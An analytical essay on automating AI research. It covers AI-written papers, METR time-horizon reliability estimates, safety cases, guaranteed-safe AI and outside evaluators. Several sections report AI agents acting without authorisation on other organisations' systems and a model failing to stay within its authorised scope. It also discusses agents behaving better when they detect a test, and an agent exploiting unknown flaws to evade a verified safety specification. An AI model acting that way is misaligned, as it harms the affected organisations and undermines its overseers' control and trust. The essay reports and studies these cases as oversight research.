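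The team found no significant cheating. The agent dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce its results. An auditor looking for invented data would have passed both papers, even though they contained unsupported conclusions.

It is unclear whether an AI reviewer could replace the human supervisor. The AI reviewer raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the AI reviewer can judge research would require good papers as well as bad ones.

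Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team repeated one of the studies with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw almost all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Much of AI development may consist of improving a known score, which agents already do well.

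Newer models seem to share the weakness. METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November. In one of its tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

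### Why a long task is not a reliable one

Forecasts about automated research often rely on another of METR's measures. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and compared those times with how often AI models succeeded. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person, but it will fail at about half of such tasks.

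Few employers would leave a process unsupervised at that rate. To estimate what happens at higher rates, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time a task requires. Success then declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

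P = (1/2)^(t/h)

The longest task it can complete with probability P is therefore

t = h × ln(P) / ln(1/2)

In spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. The second column of the table applies Ord's formula to a horizon of exactly 16 hours. The third column uses a later mathematical model in which the failure rate declines with the length of the task.

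| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

Under the constant-rate model, an agent that completes a 16-hour task half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. A project that requires 100 such 14-minute tasks in a row to succeed would be completed only 37% of the time.

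The model is a rough guide. It predicted an 80% horizon of five hours for Mythos Preview, but Blockchain News' *claude mythos hits 3 hour metr horizon* gives a measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It also considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

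Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and declines when k is below 1. The estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6, the value used in the third column. Ord accepts this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. It implies that AI models are less reliable on short tasks than he had thought and more reliable on long ones. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but implies a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

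The decline in the failure rate may reflect a changing mix of tasks rather than tasks becoming safer. Suppose an agent starts with equal numbers of two kinds of task. Each hour, it fails 1% of the remaining tasks of the first kind and 50% of the second. Its average failure rate in the first hour is about 25%. By the tenth hour, it has failed almost all the tasks of the second kind, so the average among those that remain is about 1%, even though the rate for each kind hasn't changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture like this can produce the same curves that others had taken as evidence of a declining rate.

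Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding on both of two attempts at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding on one attempt at a two-hour task of similar difficulty. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining rate, and some with results that suggested a rising one. This analysis depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer.

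In METR's tests, GPT-5's failures clustered on particular tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent several times can reveal the mixed cases, because its answers may differ. Repeated runs don't help with tasks the agent always fails, and if its answers are wrong in the same way each time, their agreement may even reassure the supervisor.

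### From the benchmark to the office

METR's November update raised the estimates again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks agents can manage in real work are much shorter. OpenAI's figures support him. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

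The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's staff may use several models and an agent that fails alone may succeed after one short correction. But much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, whereas a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation or an unwritten preference. A laboratory that decided how much to supervise its agents from the benchmark figure alone would leave them unsupervised on many tasks that they usually fail.

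### Unauthorised actions and the pauses that followed

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic acted without authorisation on the computer systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

After discovering this in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

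Pausing work on one model can shift it to others. In August, OpenAI further restricted the use of Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but use by other models rose by 17% and made up for 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. If Astra was the main danger, the restrictions still achieved their purpose, but they hardly reduced the total amount of this training.

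In late September, the Associated Press reported a second, broader pause after OpenAI disclosed further unauthorised activity. The company said that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests revealed the problem before customers had the model. OpenAI then developed GPT-6.2 Astra, and by November its researchers were discussing where the ideas behind that model had come from.

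### Proving that an agent stays within limits

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees before a powerful system acts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components for providing them. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often something goes wrong.

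For a research agent, the world model might describe what each program on a company's computers can read, which machines it can contact, and how much computing power it can use. The specification might require that each plan have at most a one-in-a-million chance of sending data outside the company. The verifier approves the agent's plan only if it can prove that the plan meets this limit. If agents carried out 10,000 approved plans a day and each plan only just met the limit, a plan would send data outside the company about once every 100 days. Engineers could trust the verifier without understanding how the agent arrived at its plan.

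Critics object above all to the world model. A formal proof holds in practice only if the model matches reality, and a model of a computer network would have to include security flaws that its engineers have not yet found. An agent that is good at finding such flaws could use one to violate the specification even though its plan had passed verification. Supporters can reply that the model can allow for uncertainty and the verifier can reject any plan whose effects it cannot bound, but the agent becomes less useful as the verifier rejects more plans.

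Some safety rules are also hard to specify. Engineers can define "sends no data outside the company" fairly precisely, but they would find it much harder to define "does not help anyone build a dangerous weapon", since a harmless-looking result can have harmful uses. Following the rules does not make the research good. An agent that never violated a safety rule could have produced both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

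In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, supports this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple was appointed to direct. The original plan was to develop mathematical tools for models, specifications and proofs, have AI do much of the writing, and apply the results in areas such as energy networks. An AI "gatekeeper" would check other systems' proposed actions. The programme develops methods and tools, but it does not currently offer guarantees for a laboratory's research agents. Success with an energy network would be encouraging, but engineers already have good models of electricity flow, and nothing comparable exists for AI research.

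### Safety cases and evaluators inside the laboratory

The developers propose to rely more on tests and outside scrutiny. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned, meaning that it matches its developers' intentions. In September 2026 it also proposed that developers make a safety case before training continues. This is earlier than in aviation, where manufacturers have to justify the finished product. The events of 2026 show that an AI agent can do harm before its training and testing are over.

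A safety case for training would have to account for a very large number of runs. If agents complete 10,000 randomly chosen test runs without an unauthorised action, the developer can be 95% confident that such actions occur in fewer than about three runs in 10,000. In a next stage of training with a million runs, up to about 300 could still include unauthorised actions. The safety case would therefore also need evidence that barriers around the agents would contain most of these actions.

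The test runs might not represent training either. Kirgis and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because it is becoming infeasible to hide this from capable models. If an agent behaves better when it detects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Training also changes the model, so developers need new evidence at each stage. They can check more often to catch new behaviours sooner, but this slows down training.

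If developers had to provide more evidence for more capable models, regulators would need a shared measure of capability. Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that scores from different developers are hard to compare. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, have similar scores, so a rule based only on perplexity would have missed most of the progress between them.

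Someone also has to check the developer's evidence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories and committed the company to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. METR's stay at Anthropic, which had begun a month earlier, gives some idea of what such evaluators can achieve. METR's evaluators saw results from unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

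METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers advance faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. The evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

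Evaluators can also compare a company's conduct with its promises. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. METR can only publish such a finding, whereas an aviation regulator that reached a similar conclusion about an aircraft could refuse to certify it.

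### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who worked at Hugging Face, rank AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. The highest level is an agent that can write and run its own code without limits set by a person. They argue that the risks to people increase with each level, because an agent with more control can turn a single error into a series of harmful actions. They recommend agents with partial autonomy, under meaningful human control.

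One example is from 1980, when US warning systems falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack. People compared the warning with other sources and recognised the mistake. A machine with authority to respond by itself might have started a war.

OpenAI argues for going further on the grounds that automated researchers could help solve the alignment problem and build defences against dangerous AI. If they succeeded, refusing to build them would sacrifice safety as well as convenience. Mitchell and colleagues can answer that agents could do much of this work with people in control, as they do at OpenAI now. The main remaining benefit of full autonomy would then be speed, which could still matter considerably if people become the slowest part of the process, or if a less careful competitor does not wait for them.

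Human control can also fail, as when the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not notice that their ship was off course. A researcher who supervises many agents may miss errors in the same way, and by mid-October more than one in ten of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 at once. A ban on fully autonomous agents would not affect these agents, because each has a human supervisor. To affect them, the rule would also have to state how much of their work the supervisor must check.
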